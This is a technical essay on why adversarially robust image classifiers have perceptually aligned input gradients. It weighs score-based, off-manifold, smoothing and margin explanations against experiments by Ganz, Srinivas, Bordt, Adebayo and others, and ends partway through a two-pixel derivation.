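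The gradient points along μ_y − x whatever the value of s, so its cosine with the target is 1. (Ganz and colleagues note that one can also multiply the mean by a constant, which only moves the Gaussian's centre.)

Real photographs are very different from this, but the score of a class's blurred training images points towards the class mean at very high noise and towards the nearest image at very low noise. The class-mean and nearest-neighbour targets are therefore scores at the two extremes of the noise scale, and the diffusion targets are scores at intermediate levels. Robustness was highest at those intermediate levels, so one could read the three results as support for the score account at a suitable noise level.

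The single-image target doesn't fit this reading. It is the score of a distribution in which every ship is one particular ship plus white noise, which blurring real data could not produce. Yet it gave almost exactly the same Euclidean robustness as the class mean. A network can evidently become much more robust while its gradients follow the score of a badly wrong density, so robustness alone is no reason to believe that a classifier's gradients approximate the score of the data.

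Expanding the square in the Gaussian formula suggests why the choice of picture matters so little:

$$-\tfrac12\|x-\mu_y\|^2=\mu_y\cdot x-\tfrac12\|\mu_y\|^2-\tfrac12\|x\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it is one choice of g, the function that one can add to all the logits without changing any prediction. Averages of many photographs are blurry and resemble each other, so most of the target μ_y − x may come from this shared term. Suppose the distance from the overall mean to each class mean is a fifth of the distance from the overall mean to x, and the two directions are perpendicular. If all the logits had the same gradient, pointing from x to the overall mean, that gradient would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with every target, despite containing no information about the classes.

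Since g can't make a network robust, the benefit must come from the alignment term's effect on the rest of the gradient. A logit's gradient is the sum of a part of length a along the target and a perpendicular part e. For small e, the term 1 − cos is approximately ‖e‖²/(2a²), so it penalises everything perpendicular to the target, which on CIFAR-10 means 3,071 of the 3,072 directions. Ganz and colleagues emphasise that they constrain the gradient's direction and not its length. But if most of a comes from g, the penalty falls on the class-specific gradients and works much like a penalty on the length of the posterior gradient. Making g very steep could reduce the penalty, though weight decay discourages this.

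If this is right, the crude targets work mainly by smoothing the logits. One test would be to use the target −x for every class, which contains no class information, or to give each class a fixed pattern of smooth noise as its picture. If robustness stayed near 47%, the direction would hardly matter. Ganz and colleagues don't report such a control. Their score targets contain no shared −x term, so the alignment term acts directly on the differences between classes, which may also help explain the advantage of these targets.

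A small experiment by Ganz and colleagues fits the off-manifold account instead. They placed two classes in alternating clusters along a straight line in the plane and trained a small network with nearest-neighbour targets. These targets were exactly tangent to the data manifold because every nearest neighbour lies on the same line. The network's accuracy under attack was 75.5%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training.

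Ganz and colleagues also added their alignment term to adversarial training. With TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and from 57.41% to 62.66% under attacks limited by Euclidean distance. If the targets were again differences of scores, as in most of their later experiments, adversarial training alone had probably not fully aligned the posterior gradient with that difference. The gain could also come from extra smoothing, and the −x control would again help to rule that out.

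## Measuring whether gradients look meaningful to people

The cosine measures agreement with one reference vector, but the original observation was that people can recognize things in robust networks' gradients. Ganz and colleagues point out that a picture can change in countless ways that make it look more like a given class, so countless gradients would be equally good. A gradient could therefore look meaningful and still have a low cosine with the score. Researchers have tried to measure how meaningful gradients look by asking people, using a neural network that imitates people's similarity judgements, generating images, and checking whether the gradient is largest on the object.

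### Asking people to compare pictures

Bordt and colleagues asked 30 student volunteers, most with no experience in machine learning, to compare pairs of pictures showing attributions. An attribution, such as the gradient or Input × Gradient, gives each pixel a value. The students learned nothing about gradients or manifolds beforehand. For each pair, they chose one picture or answered that the two were similar.

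| Pictures compared | Question | Average tangent fractions | Chose the lower fraction | Chose the higher fraction | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: plain gradient and Input × Gradient | Which better highlights the object? | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 | 217 | 47 |
| Digits: normal part and tangent part of an attribution | Which is more structured? | 0 and 1 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Digits: two randomly chosen attributions for one image | Which is more structured? | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 | 315 | 142 |

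On CIFAR-10, 86% of the answers that expressed a preference favored the picture with the higher tangent fraction. But that picture was always Input × Gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the photograph, so the object's outline can come from the photograph. A study could measure the photograph's contribution by adding maps that multiply the photograph by random noise.

The 580 to 0 result is weak evidence about classifiers. Even a random tangent vector looks structured, so splitting random noise into its tangent and normal parts would probably have given the same result. In the third task, which is fairer, 69% of the preferences were for the attribution with the higher fraction, although the average fractions differed by only 0.06. Input × Gradient was presumably among those attributions too.

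Each student made 10 CIFAR-10 decisions from a pool of 15 cases, so each case received about 20 answers. Bordt and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 from t-tests. If the tests treated all the answers as independent, they overstated the evidence, because answers about the same case tend to agree. The CIFAR-10 preference is strong enough that I expect it would still appear in a test that accounts for this, but 15 photographs are a small sample of the dataset. The study tests whether tangent fractions predict how gradients look to people. None of the tasks compared a robust network's gradient with an ordinary one's, so the study doesn't show whether robust training improves their appearance.

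People also judge a rendered picture of the gradient, which can differ a lot from the gradient itself. For the photographs and medical scans in their paper, Bordt and colleagues averaged each map over its colour channels and selected the values above 75% of the maximum. They blurred these with a Gaussian of standard deviation 10 pixels, gave the blurred part 80% of the weight, and laid the result over the image. The students' CIFAR-10 task also showed highlights in red, so its pictures may have been processed the same way. If so, the students were mostly comparing the positions of a few smooth blobs.

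The students were told that there was no right or wrong answer to which picture is more structured. Ross and Doshi-Velez's pilot study was better in this respect, because people named the digit they saw, so one could count how often it was the attack's target. In a similar test for gradients, people would see a gradient on its own and pick which of ten photographs it came from. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Including edge maps of the photographs would show how well people do with pictures that show the object but are made without a classifier.

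### LPIPS on pictures of gradients

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to replace purely visual judgements with a number. They chose LPIPS because earlier work had found that it matches human similarity judgements well. LPIPS passes two pictures a and b through a trained network, in this case AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and compares the activations:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(a,b)=\sum_l\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_p\big\|w_l\odot(\hat a_{l,p}-\hat b_{l,p})\big\|^2$$

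Here â_{l,p} is the vector of activations at position p of layer l scaled to unit length, N_l is the number of positions in the layer, and w_l contains one weight per activation. Richard Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LPIPS in 2018, fitted these weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original.

Srinivas and colleagues computed LPIPS between each gradient and a diffusion model's score, and reported 1 − LPIPS so that higher values mean greater similarity. Moderately robust networks had the gradients most similar to the score. To check the measure, they displayed example gradients and found that those with high values looked like the score, while those of the least and most robust networks did not. However, they judged the resemblance themselves, using pictures labelled with the LPIPS values.

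The main objection to using LPIPS on gradients is that AlexNet learned from photographs and LPIPS's weights come from judgements about photographs. A gradient has positive and negative entries, no natural brightness, and often a few extreme values, so it has to be converted to pixel values first. Srinivas and colleagues don't describe how they did this. Suppose the conversion maps zero to mid-grey and the largest entry to white or black. If one entry is 20 times larger than all the others, the others end up within about 6 grey levels of mid-grey. Two unrelated gradients could then look nearly identical.

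AlexNet was also designed for much larger images. On a 32 × 32 image, three of the five layers that LPIPS compares have only a single position, so LPIPS can't compare those layers region by region unless the image is enlarged first.

LPIPS values also have no sign. A picture and its negative have a cosine of −1, but their edges are in the same places, so they may well be fairly similar under LPIPS. The score partly resembles the photograph's fine detail with the sign reversed. A gradient that traces the photograph's edges, as the margin account might predict, could therefore get a good LPIPS value while pointing away from the score. The smoothing account also predicts higher LPIPS similarity, since a gradient with less speckle should look more like a smooth score. A high LPIPS similarity is thus not specific to the score account.

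No one appears to have tested whether LPIPS agrees with human judgements of gradient pictures. To test this directly, one could show people a score and the gradients of two networks, and ask which gradient looks more like the score. One could then count how often the gradient they choose also has the smaller LPIPS distance to the score.

Small adversarial changes to a picture can also greatly alter the activations of an ordinary network such as AlexNet, which LPIPS uses. R-LPIPS, a newer version, uses adversarially robust features instead. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to pictures of animal faces that had been altered to try to change a classifier's decision while staying close to the original. The LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.61 for one method and 0.85 for another, but the R-LPIPS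 distances were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.67. Zaher and colleagues conclude that standard LPIPS can be too optimistic.

That evidence is about altered photographs, and the best method in that comparison used a robust network's features to measure distance. Judging gradients this way would be circular, because a measure built on a robust network may give high scores to whatever robust networks respond to, including features that mean little to people. AlexNet has faults, but it wasn't trained in the same way as the networks under test.

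### Following the gradient and judging the image

Generating an image by following a target class's gradient requires no reference vector, but researchers still have to judge the image. Some did so by eye, while others used a second classifier or a generative-quality score. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. For example, the robust classifier of Santurkar and colleagues beat BigGAN on the Inception Score but not on the Fréchet Inception Distance.

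The Fréchet Inception Distance also relies on an ordinary network's features. Zaher and colleagues compared it with a robust version on the same animal faces. One method scored better than another on the standard measure (18.5 compared with 23.5) but worse on the robust version (50.1 compared with 46.7).

Results also depend on when one stops following the gradient. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of inputs the network assigns to the class with high confidence, usually above 90%, and distinguish it from the set of natural images that people would confidently put in the class. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often have at least 95% confidence on real test images, but robust networks have only 60% to 70% on the ones they classify correctly. If one stops at 90% confidence, a robust network's image must therefore reach a much higher confidence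 than that network gives a typical real image, while an ordinary network's image can stop at a lower one. The robust network's image could show the class more clearly for this reason alone. Stopping both images at the same distance from the starting image would avoid the problem.

Even when a robust network generates recognisable images, its class boundaries may differ from people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests robust ImageNet classifiers on images they disagree on. To make each image, a search algorithm varied the input to BigGAN until two classifiers each gave high probability to a different preassigned class. The search used no gradients, so the images don't depend on how any classifier's gradients look. In 10,080 judgements of 1,008 such images, people classified the images consistently, but individual classifiers agreed with them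 mostly at chance level.

Part of this result follows from the design. At most one of the two classifiers can agree with people on any one image, so average agreement over the pair can't exceed one half. The more informative finding is that few individual classifiers did better than chance. But the experiment tests where the boundaries between classes lie, and a network could misplace them and still have gradients that look meaningful at ordinary photographs.

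*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) raises a problem for any test that uses generated images. It found that when an image gradually changes from one interpretation to another, people and classifiers differ systematically in where they switch. The paper doesn't establish whether the classifiers' training or the statistics of the generated images cause the difference. Similarly, if people don't recognise an image made by following gradients, the step size or the starting image may be responsible, even if each gradient was reasonable.

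### Checking whether the gradient is on the object

Localisation measures depend only on where a gradient is large. One such measure takes the absolute value at each pixel and counts how many of the largest values fall inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Another correlates the gradient's map with a map of the parts of the picture that people have marked as important. Srinivas and colleagues cite work by Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) that used robust networks' gradients to improve object localisation, so the alignment has some practical value.

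These measures need baselines. If the object's box covers 60% of the picture, about 60% of the largest values in random noise will fall inside it. A blurred disc in the centre of every picture may score higher, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a gradient that raises the class probability gets the same score as its negative, which lowers it.

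A low value may also mean that the classifier itself uses the wrong part of the picture. On retinal photographs, Bordt and colleagues write that the plain gradient "wrongly" focuses on the pupil, while SmoothGrad seems to highlight regions away from it. But if the network relies on the pupil, the plain gradient correctly highlights it and the SmoothGrad map is misleading. One could test this by covering the pupil and seeing whether the prediction changes, but not by comparing the maps with a doctor's idea of where to look.

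### Randomising the network's weights

An edge detector produces a map in which anyone can recognise the object, and it involves no classifier at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that such edge maps look strikingly similar to the maps from some popular explanation methods. They proposed a control that works as follows:

1. Compute the map for a trained network.
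2. Replace the weights of the network's last layer with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If a map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients changed substantially and passed this test. Guided Backprop, which modifies the gradient calculation by setting negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that such methods perform well on other measures of explanation quality even though they are independent of the network's parameters.

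For Input × Gradient, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. A bird's shape was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation remained high between the maps' absolute values but fell to zero almost immediately between the signed maps.

Let x be the image, g the original gradient and g′ the gradient after the weights are randomised. The signed maps have entries xᵢgᵢ and xᵢg′ᵢ. If the signs of g′ are random, the products xᵢ²gᵢg′ᵢ average out to zero. But both maps are zero wherever the image is black, whatever the weights are, so their absolute values can still correlate. For a digit whose white strokes cover a tenth of the picture, with independent Gaussian gradients, the ordinary correlation is zero on average between the signed maps and 0.61 between their absolute values. The signed comparison is therefore the appropriate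 one for the score account, where the sign matters.

Recent work still uses the test with absolute correlations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports higher similarity when it is measured by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation. Because the similarity is low overall, the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong regions. The gradients of ordinary networks pass the test, even though they usually look like noise.

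Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The plain gradients differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of each digit's strokes. In the similar experiment described earlier, Bordt and colleagues found that gradients still aligned somewhat with the tangent space after training on random labels. The two findings are compatible because a gradient can lie partly in the tangent space under both sets of labels but point in a different direction within it.

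The table compares several kinds of picture on three of these criteria. The tangent fractions are for the generated digits. The effects of randomising an ordinary network's weights come from Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on other datasets.

| Picture | Looks structured? | Tangent fraction | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tangent vector | Yes | 1 | None |
| Edge map of the image | Yes | Not reported | None |
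| Guided Backprop, ordinary network | Yes | Not reported | Almost none |
| Input × Gradient, ordinary network | Yes | 0.40 | Signs change, outline remains |
| Plain gradient, ordinary network | Hardly | 0.31 | Changes substantially |
| Plain gradient, robust network | Yes | 0.68 | Not reported |

In Bordt and colleagues' training curves, an untrained network's tangent fraction was at chance, so the values of 0.31 and 0.68 come from what the networks learned rather than their architecture. This provides part of the missing control, but Srinivas and colleagues report no such control for LPIPS. One could randomise a robust network's weights layer by layer, recomputing the gradient's similarity to the score at each stage, and also measure the similarity between the score and an edge map of each photograph. If the edge map came as close to the score as the robust gradient does, the LPIPS result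 would be evidence only that the gradient and the score both contain the object's edges. Passing these tests would make LPIPS more credible, but it wouldn't favour any of the four accounts, since they all attribute the gradient's structure to learned weights.

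## Varying the strength of robust training

Most of the studies so far compare one ordinary network with one robust network. Nearly every measure rises with robust training, as all four accounts predict. Training a series of increasingly robust networks gives a curve of each measure against robustness, and the accounts can predict different shapes for that curve.

### The sweep on CIFAR-10

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four objectives. For each objective, they increased one number that sets the strength of robust training.

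| Training | Loss for an image x with label y | Number varied |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm regularisation | ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∇f(x)‖² | Penalty weight λ |
| Smoothness penalty | ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × average of ‖f(x + u) − f(x)‖² | Penalty weight λ |
| Randomized smoothing | Average of ℓ(f(x + u), y) | Standard deviation of u |
| Adversarial training | ℓ(f(x + δ), y) for the worst δ an attack finds | Euclidean radius ε |

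Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, f is the network, and u is Gaussian noise. In the smoothness penalty, the standard deviation of u stays fixed. The main curves show the mean and range over ten random seeds.

The curves are based on four measurements. The first two were the changes in output under random perturbations of a fixed size, along the estimated tangent space and normal to it. The third was test accuracy, and the fourth was the LPIPS similarity between the input gradient and a diffusion model's score at σ = 0.5. Errors in the autoencoder used to estimate the tangent space affect the first two measurements, and LPIPS was designed for photographs rather than pictures of gradients.

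With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to normal perturbations than to tangent ones. As the strength increased, the normal sensitivity fell steadily while the tangent sensitivity stayed roughly constant, so the order reversed. Only at higher strengths did the tangent sensitivity fall as well, and accuracy dropped steeply along with it. The similarity to the score rose at first, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Srinivas and colleagues divide the curve into three regimes:

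| Regime | Sensitivity to normal perturbations | Sensitivity to tangent perturbations | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High, falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned | Below the tangent sensitivity | Roughly constant | High | Near its peak |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

They conclude that robustness benchmarks should distinguish tangent from normal perturbations, and suggest that a network should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

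The off-manifold account in its simplest form does not easily explain the decline at the strong end. The tangent fraction of a gradient depends only on the ratio of the two sensitivities. If both shrink by the same factor, the fraction stays the same, and the account gives no reason for the gradient to look less like a score. The account predicts the decline only if the ratio also moves back towards normal directions, and Srinivas and colleagues discuss the two sensitivities at the strong end but not their ratio.

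### The argument from the training loss

Robust training treats all directions in pixel space alike, so it can't by itself explain why the normal sensitivity falls first. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the loss because, as explained earlier, only the tangent part of a gradient penalty conflicts with accuracy. If they are right, the training loss should rise and accuracy on new images should drop when the tangent sensitivity falls. The accuracy curves are consistent with the predicted drop.

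The argument explains the order of the changes better than how gradual they were. If nothing opposes shrinking the normal part, even a tiny λ should eventually drive it to zero, yet the measured sensitivity declined gradually as λ increased. Training may have stopped before a weak penalty had its full effect. Alternatively, directions normal to the estimated manifold may carry some information about the class, so suppressing them would make classification worse. Longer training at a small λ would help to distinguish these explanations, since the normal sensitivity would keep falling under the first and level off under the second.

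For large values of λ, Srinivas and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to the increase in λ but still trained for 200 passes through the data. Some of the accuracy lost at these values may therefore come from networks that had not finished learning. However, they mention reducing the learning rate only for the two penalties, and the other objectives gave the same pattern.

### Larger photographs

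On ImageNet-64x64, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially, with three attack steps per image, and compared the gradient of the predicted class's logit with a conditional score at σ = 1.2. The similarity again rose with the radius and then fell together with accuracy. On full-size ImageNet, they used networks that Salman and colleagues had trained and published. The similarity rose with robustness in these networks too, but the decline was seen only in the networks that Srinivas and colleagues trained themselves, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64x64.

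The peak therefore appears on two datasets, each with one noise level σ for the reference. The noise levels differ, but so do the images, the diffusion models and the choice of gradient, so comparing the datasets can't show whether the position of the peak depends on σ.

### Small radii

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, looked more closely at weak adversarial training. They trained networks with radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and, judging by eye, found perceptually aligned gradients even in networks that were not very robust to attacks. Networks trained with small or middle radii often gave the best results on new tasks and at locating objects.

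So the visible structure doesn't need much robustness, which fits with sensitivity normal to the manifold falling early as the training radius grows. The results on new tasks are harder to interpret, because a network trained with a large radius is less accurate and could locate objects poorly for that reason, even if its gradients were as well aligned as the other networks'.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues ran an earlier sweep, with five networks at each of six or seven radii per dataset. They computed correlations rather than looking for a peak, relating robustness to alignment with Δ (the estimated direction to the nearest image of another class) and to alignment with the image itself.

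| Dataset | Correlation for Δ | Correlation for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Squares | 0.883 | 0.870 |
| Digits 3 and 5 | 0.861 | 0.591 |
| MNIST | 0.897 | 0.185 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.280 | 0.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

Robustness usually increases with the radius, so any other quantity that increases with the radius will correlate with it. High correlations are therefore weak evidence about causes, and low ones are more informative. On MNIST, alignment with the image barely correlated with robustness, which counts against a simple version of the margin account. The X-ray results were the opposite, but those networks classified only about 65% of clean images correctly, and their robustness varied widely between repetitions.

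A correlation of 0.996 makes a peak in the CIFAR-10 results very unlikely, but the sweep may have stopped before reaching one. The CIFAR-10 network in their main comparison used a limit of about 1.3 grey levels per pixel value, and they chose its settings to keep the loss of accuracy within 4%. If the radii in the sweep were of similar size, it covered only the rising side of the curve.

### Two Gaussian classes at every radius

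Srinivas and colleagues interpret the peak in similarity, if it is real, as the point where the network is closest to the Bayes-optimal classifier. An exactly solvable model suggests another interpretation, in which the peak depends on the noise level of the reference.

The classifier with the lowest possible error under attack is known for two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, when an attacker may move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) found it in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) restated the result in a simpler form in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*.

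The attacker's best plan is to shift every image of the first class by −z and every image of the second by z, with the same vector z throughout. This leaves two Gaussians with means ±(μ − z), which overlap more than before. The attacker picks the z of length at most ε that brings them closest together, measured relative to their spread. The best response is the ordinary optimal classifier for the shifted classes, which is linear with weights

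$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z),\qquad z=\arg\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$$

A few more lines turn this into a statement about noise:

1. If ε is smaller than the length of μ, the best z has length exactly ε, and the gradient of the minimised quantity is parallel to it. So Σ⁻¹(μ − z) = z/c for some positive number c.
2. The left side is w, so z = cw.
3. Multiplying w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) by Σ gives Σw = μ − cw, and therefore w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ.
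4. The radius is the length of z, so ε = c‖(Σ + cI)⁻¹μ‖, which increases with c.

Adding Gaussian noise of variance c to every pixel changes the covariance matrix from Σ to Σ + cI. The most robust classifier at radius ε therefore has the same weights as the Bayes-optimal classifier for images with noise of variance c. The difference between the two classes' scores at noise level σ is 2(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ. This difference has the same direction as the robust classifier's gradient when c = σ², and generally a different direction otherwise.

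In a simple example, the images have two pixels, with Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and μ = (1, 0.3). The second pixel varies little within each class, so the x₁ axis serves as the manifold, but the second pixel carries most of the information about the class. The last three columns of the table give the cosine between the classifier's gradient and the score difference at three noise levels.

| Radius ε | c | Weights | Accuracy on clean images | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
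|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 30) | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | (0.99, 15) | 99.9% | 1 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | (0.95, 5) | 98.9% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.80, 1.15) | 92.2% | 0.86 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.58 | 1 | (0.50, 0.30) | 88.0% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.89 | 5 | (0.17, 0.06) | 86.6% | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Limit, 1.04 | ∞ | Shrinking along (1, 0.3) | 86.2% | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

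With the reference at σ = 0.5 (σ² = 0.25), the cosine rises from 0.84 without robust training to 1 at a radius of about 0.35, then falls towards 0.78. The curve on CIFAR-10 has the same shape. But the peak is at a radius of 0.15 for σ = 0.1 and 0.58 for σ = 1, even though the classifiers are the same in all three columns. The classifier in the first row, which has no robust training, is Bayes-optimal for the clean data by the usual definition, yet it would belong to the "weak" regime.

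The weights also fall in the same order as the sensitivities did. Between the first row and the fourth, the normal weight drops from 30 to 1.15, while the tangent weight drops only from 1 to 0.80. Most of the decline in the tangent weight comes later. In general, the weight along a direction with variance v and class mean m is m/(v + c), which halves when c reaches v, so directions with little variance lose their weight first, even when they carry useful information. The tangent fraction rises with every row, from 0.03 to 0.96, so in this example the similarity to the score declines while the gradient is still becoming more tangent.

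Most of the accuracy loss here occurs while the normal weight is falling, because the second pixel was so informative. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, accuracy instead fell together with the tangent sensitivity, which suggests that the normal directions there carried less class information beyond what the rest of the image provided.

### Why the objectives agree

Srinivas and colleagues find it remarkable that different objectives gave the same pattern. In the Gaussian model this is unsurprising, because all of them lead to weights along (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ:

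- Training a linear classifier on images with noise of variance c makes it the Bayes-optimal classifier for those images, given enough data.
- A penalty of λ‖w‖² on a linear model trained with squared error gives the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, so c = λ. For a linear model, the smoothness penalty is the same penalty multiplied by the variance of its noise.
- Adversarial training with cross-entropy gives the weights in the table. For a linear classifier, the worst attack subtracts ε‖w‖ from the margin of every image, and the lowest loss then occurs at the same direction as the lowest error.

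We would therefore expect the objectives to agree if each effectively blurs the data in a different way, as the smoothing account suggests, even if the network has not found a manifold.

The radius and the noise are still hard to compare by size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a typical length of 28 on a CIFAR-10 image, far more than most adversarial radii. The formula doesn't equate these lengths. The attacker uses the whole radius in one harmful direction, while noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions. In the Gaussian model, ε also never exceeds the length of μ, however large c becomes.

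The exact match also depends on measuring the attack by Euclidean length. If the attacker may instead change each pixel value by at most ε, and Σ is diagonal, the result of Dan and colleagues gives

$$w_i=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)}{\Sigma_{ii}}$$

A pixel whose class mean is closer to zero than ε gets no weight, which Gaussian noise would never cause. One of their examples shows how much this matters by comparing a class difference spread evenly over all d pixels with one that lies in a single pixel. In both cases the covariance is the identity matrix and μ has length 6, so the classes are equally easy to separate without an attack. When the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 6/√d, no classifier can do better than chance in the first case, but in the second the best error rate approaches about one in a billion as d grows. For per-pixel limits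 like those of Aggarwal and colleagues, the similarity to a score difference could still peak, but with many pixels it would usually stay below 1.

Deep networks also differ from this model in that their gradients vary from image to image and training may not find the most robust classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between the best achievable error and that of trained networks widened as the radius increased, most of all on CIFAR-10. Results at the strong end of a sweep may therefore reflect poor training rather than too much robustness.

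The main CIFAR-10 comparison also used a different measurement. It compared the sum of all the logit gradients with an unconditional score, and that sum depends on g, the arbitrary function that can be added to every logit. The example instead concerns a difference between two logits and the matching difference between scores. It shows that matched scales alone can produce a peak, so the name "Bayes-aligned" is premature, but it doesn't show that the published peak arose this way.

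### Sweeping the radius and the noise level together

One could test this by varying σ as well as ε. Srinivas and colleagues kept σ fixed in each experiment.

1. Train networks at about ten Euclidean radii, from zero to well past the point where accuracy drops, with several random seeds and only real photographs.
2. At each test image, take the gradient of the difference between the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival. Adding g to both logits leaves this gradient unchanged.
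3. Compute the difference between the same two classes' conditional scores at about ten noise levels.
4. Calculate the cosine for every pair of ε and σ, and subtract the average cosine for shuffled images.
5. For each σ, find the radius with the highest value.

The last step compares networks only within one noise level, because scores at high noise are smoother and easier to estimate, which could make the cosines larger for every network.

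If the peak occurs where the training radius and σ match in scale, the best radius should increase with σ, and the high values should form a diagonal ridge across the grid. If networks capture the classes best at one particular radius, the peak should stay at that radius for every σ. The best radius might also increase with σ only up to a limit, because networks with larger radii train badly and match the score poorly at every σ.

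Measuring the ratio of tangent to normal sensitivity in the same networks would help test the off-manifold account. If the gradients keep becoming more tangent after similarity peaks, as in the Gaussian example, a loss of tangency can't explain the decline in similarity. A diagonal ridge would favour both the smoothing account and a version of the score account in which the network learns the scores of blurred data, but it would not distinguish between them.

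The peaks may be hard to locate. In the example with σ = 0.5, the cosine is at least 0.91 for every radius between 0.25 and 0.58, so small differences between seeds could move the maximum far. Very low noise levels won't help much because the score difference is hard to estimate there, and neither will very high ones, because the classes merge.

Networks trained on noisy images would give a more precise test because their noise level is known. Their similarity to the score difference should peak when σ equals the standard deviation of the training noise, so no formula is needed to convert a radius to σ. For a reference at σ = 0.5 on pixel values from −1 to 1, the matching training noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Once the networks are trained, testing another σ takes little compute because it requires only new scores.

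A third version would train the gradients directly. Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers so that their gradients aligned with score differences at one medium noise level. Repeating this at several noise levels would show whether noisier targets protect against larger attacks but reduce clean accuracy, as they would in the Gaussian model. If the noise level of the targets did not affect the attack radius at which each network did best relative to the others, the link between ε and σ would probably not extend to deep networks.

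## Class-relevant and class-irrelevant parts of an image

Photographs of dogs often contain grass, so the conditional score for dogs reflects both the grass and the dog. If the grass is unrelated to the class, it should cancel out of the posterior gradient, like the grain in the earlier example. Images with a known irrelevant part can therefore show which of the two a classifier's gradient resembles, because the conditional score should reflect that part and the posterior gradient should be zero there.

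### Signal and distractor

Srinivas and colleagues divide an image x with a mask m(x) that is 1 for some pixels and 0 for the rest. The signal is x ⊙ m(x), where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the distractor is x ⊙ (1 − m(x)). The distractor must have the same distribution in every class:

$$p\big(x\odot(1-m)\mid y\big)=p\big(x\odot(1-m)\big)$$

If several masks satisfy this, they choose the one that keeps the fewest pixels as signal. They hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the manifold of the signal, rather than the manifold of the whole image.

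They acknowledge that some datasets have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is informative and the rest is black. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background often reveals the class. However, *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) concludes from masking experiments that the division between informative parts and distractor is very probably meaningful for CelebA, a collection of face photographs.

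Taken literally, the definition doesn't count many backgrounds as irrelevant, even when they look it. Cutting a cat out of a photograph leaves a cat-shaped hole, which reveals the class. For the background to qualify, the mask would have to cover a larger region whose outline doesn't depend on the animal.

### The theorem and its premises

Srinivas and colleagues state that the input gradients of Bayes-optimal classifiers lie on the signal manifold. Their proof has four steps:

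1. The posterior gradient is one class's conditional score minus the probability-weighted mean of all the conditional scores.
2. Every conditional score is tangent to the data manifold, so the posterior gradient is too.
3. On the distractor's pixels, the conditional scores of all classes are equal.
4. The weights add up to one, so the subtraction gives zero on those pixels.

The first step is Bayes' rule and the last is arithmetic. The second is doubtful away from the manifold, as discussed earlier, although the components normal to the manifold cancel if all classes share them. The third does not follow from the definition of the distractor, as intended, because that definition concerns the marginal distribution of the distractor's pixels, while a score is a derivative of the joint density of all the pixels.

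A two-pixel example shows the difference. Let x_S be the brightness of an animal and x_D the brightness of its background, both measured from their averages. Each has a standard Gaussian distribution in both classes. In class A (camouflaged animals) their correlation is +ρ, and in class B (conspicuous animals) it is −ρ. Either pixel alone says nothing about the class, so x_D qualifies as a distractor. The log densities are

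$$\log p(x_S,x_D\mid y)=-\frac{x_S^2\mp 2\rho\,x_Sx_D+x_D^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}+\text{constant}$$

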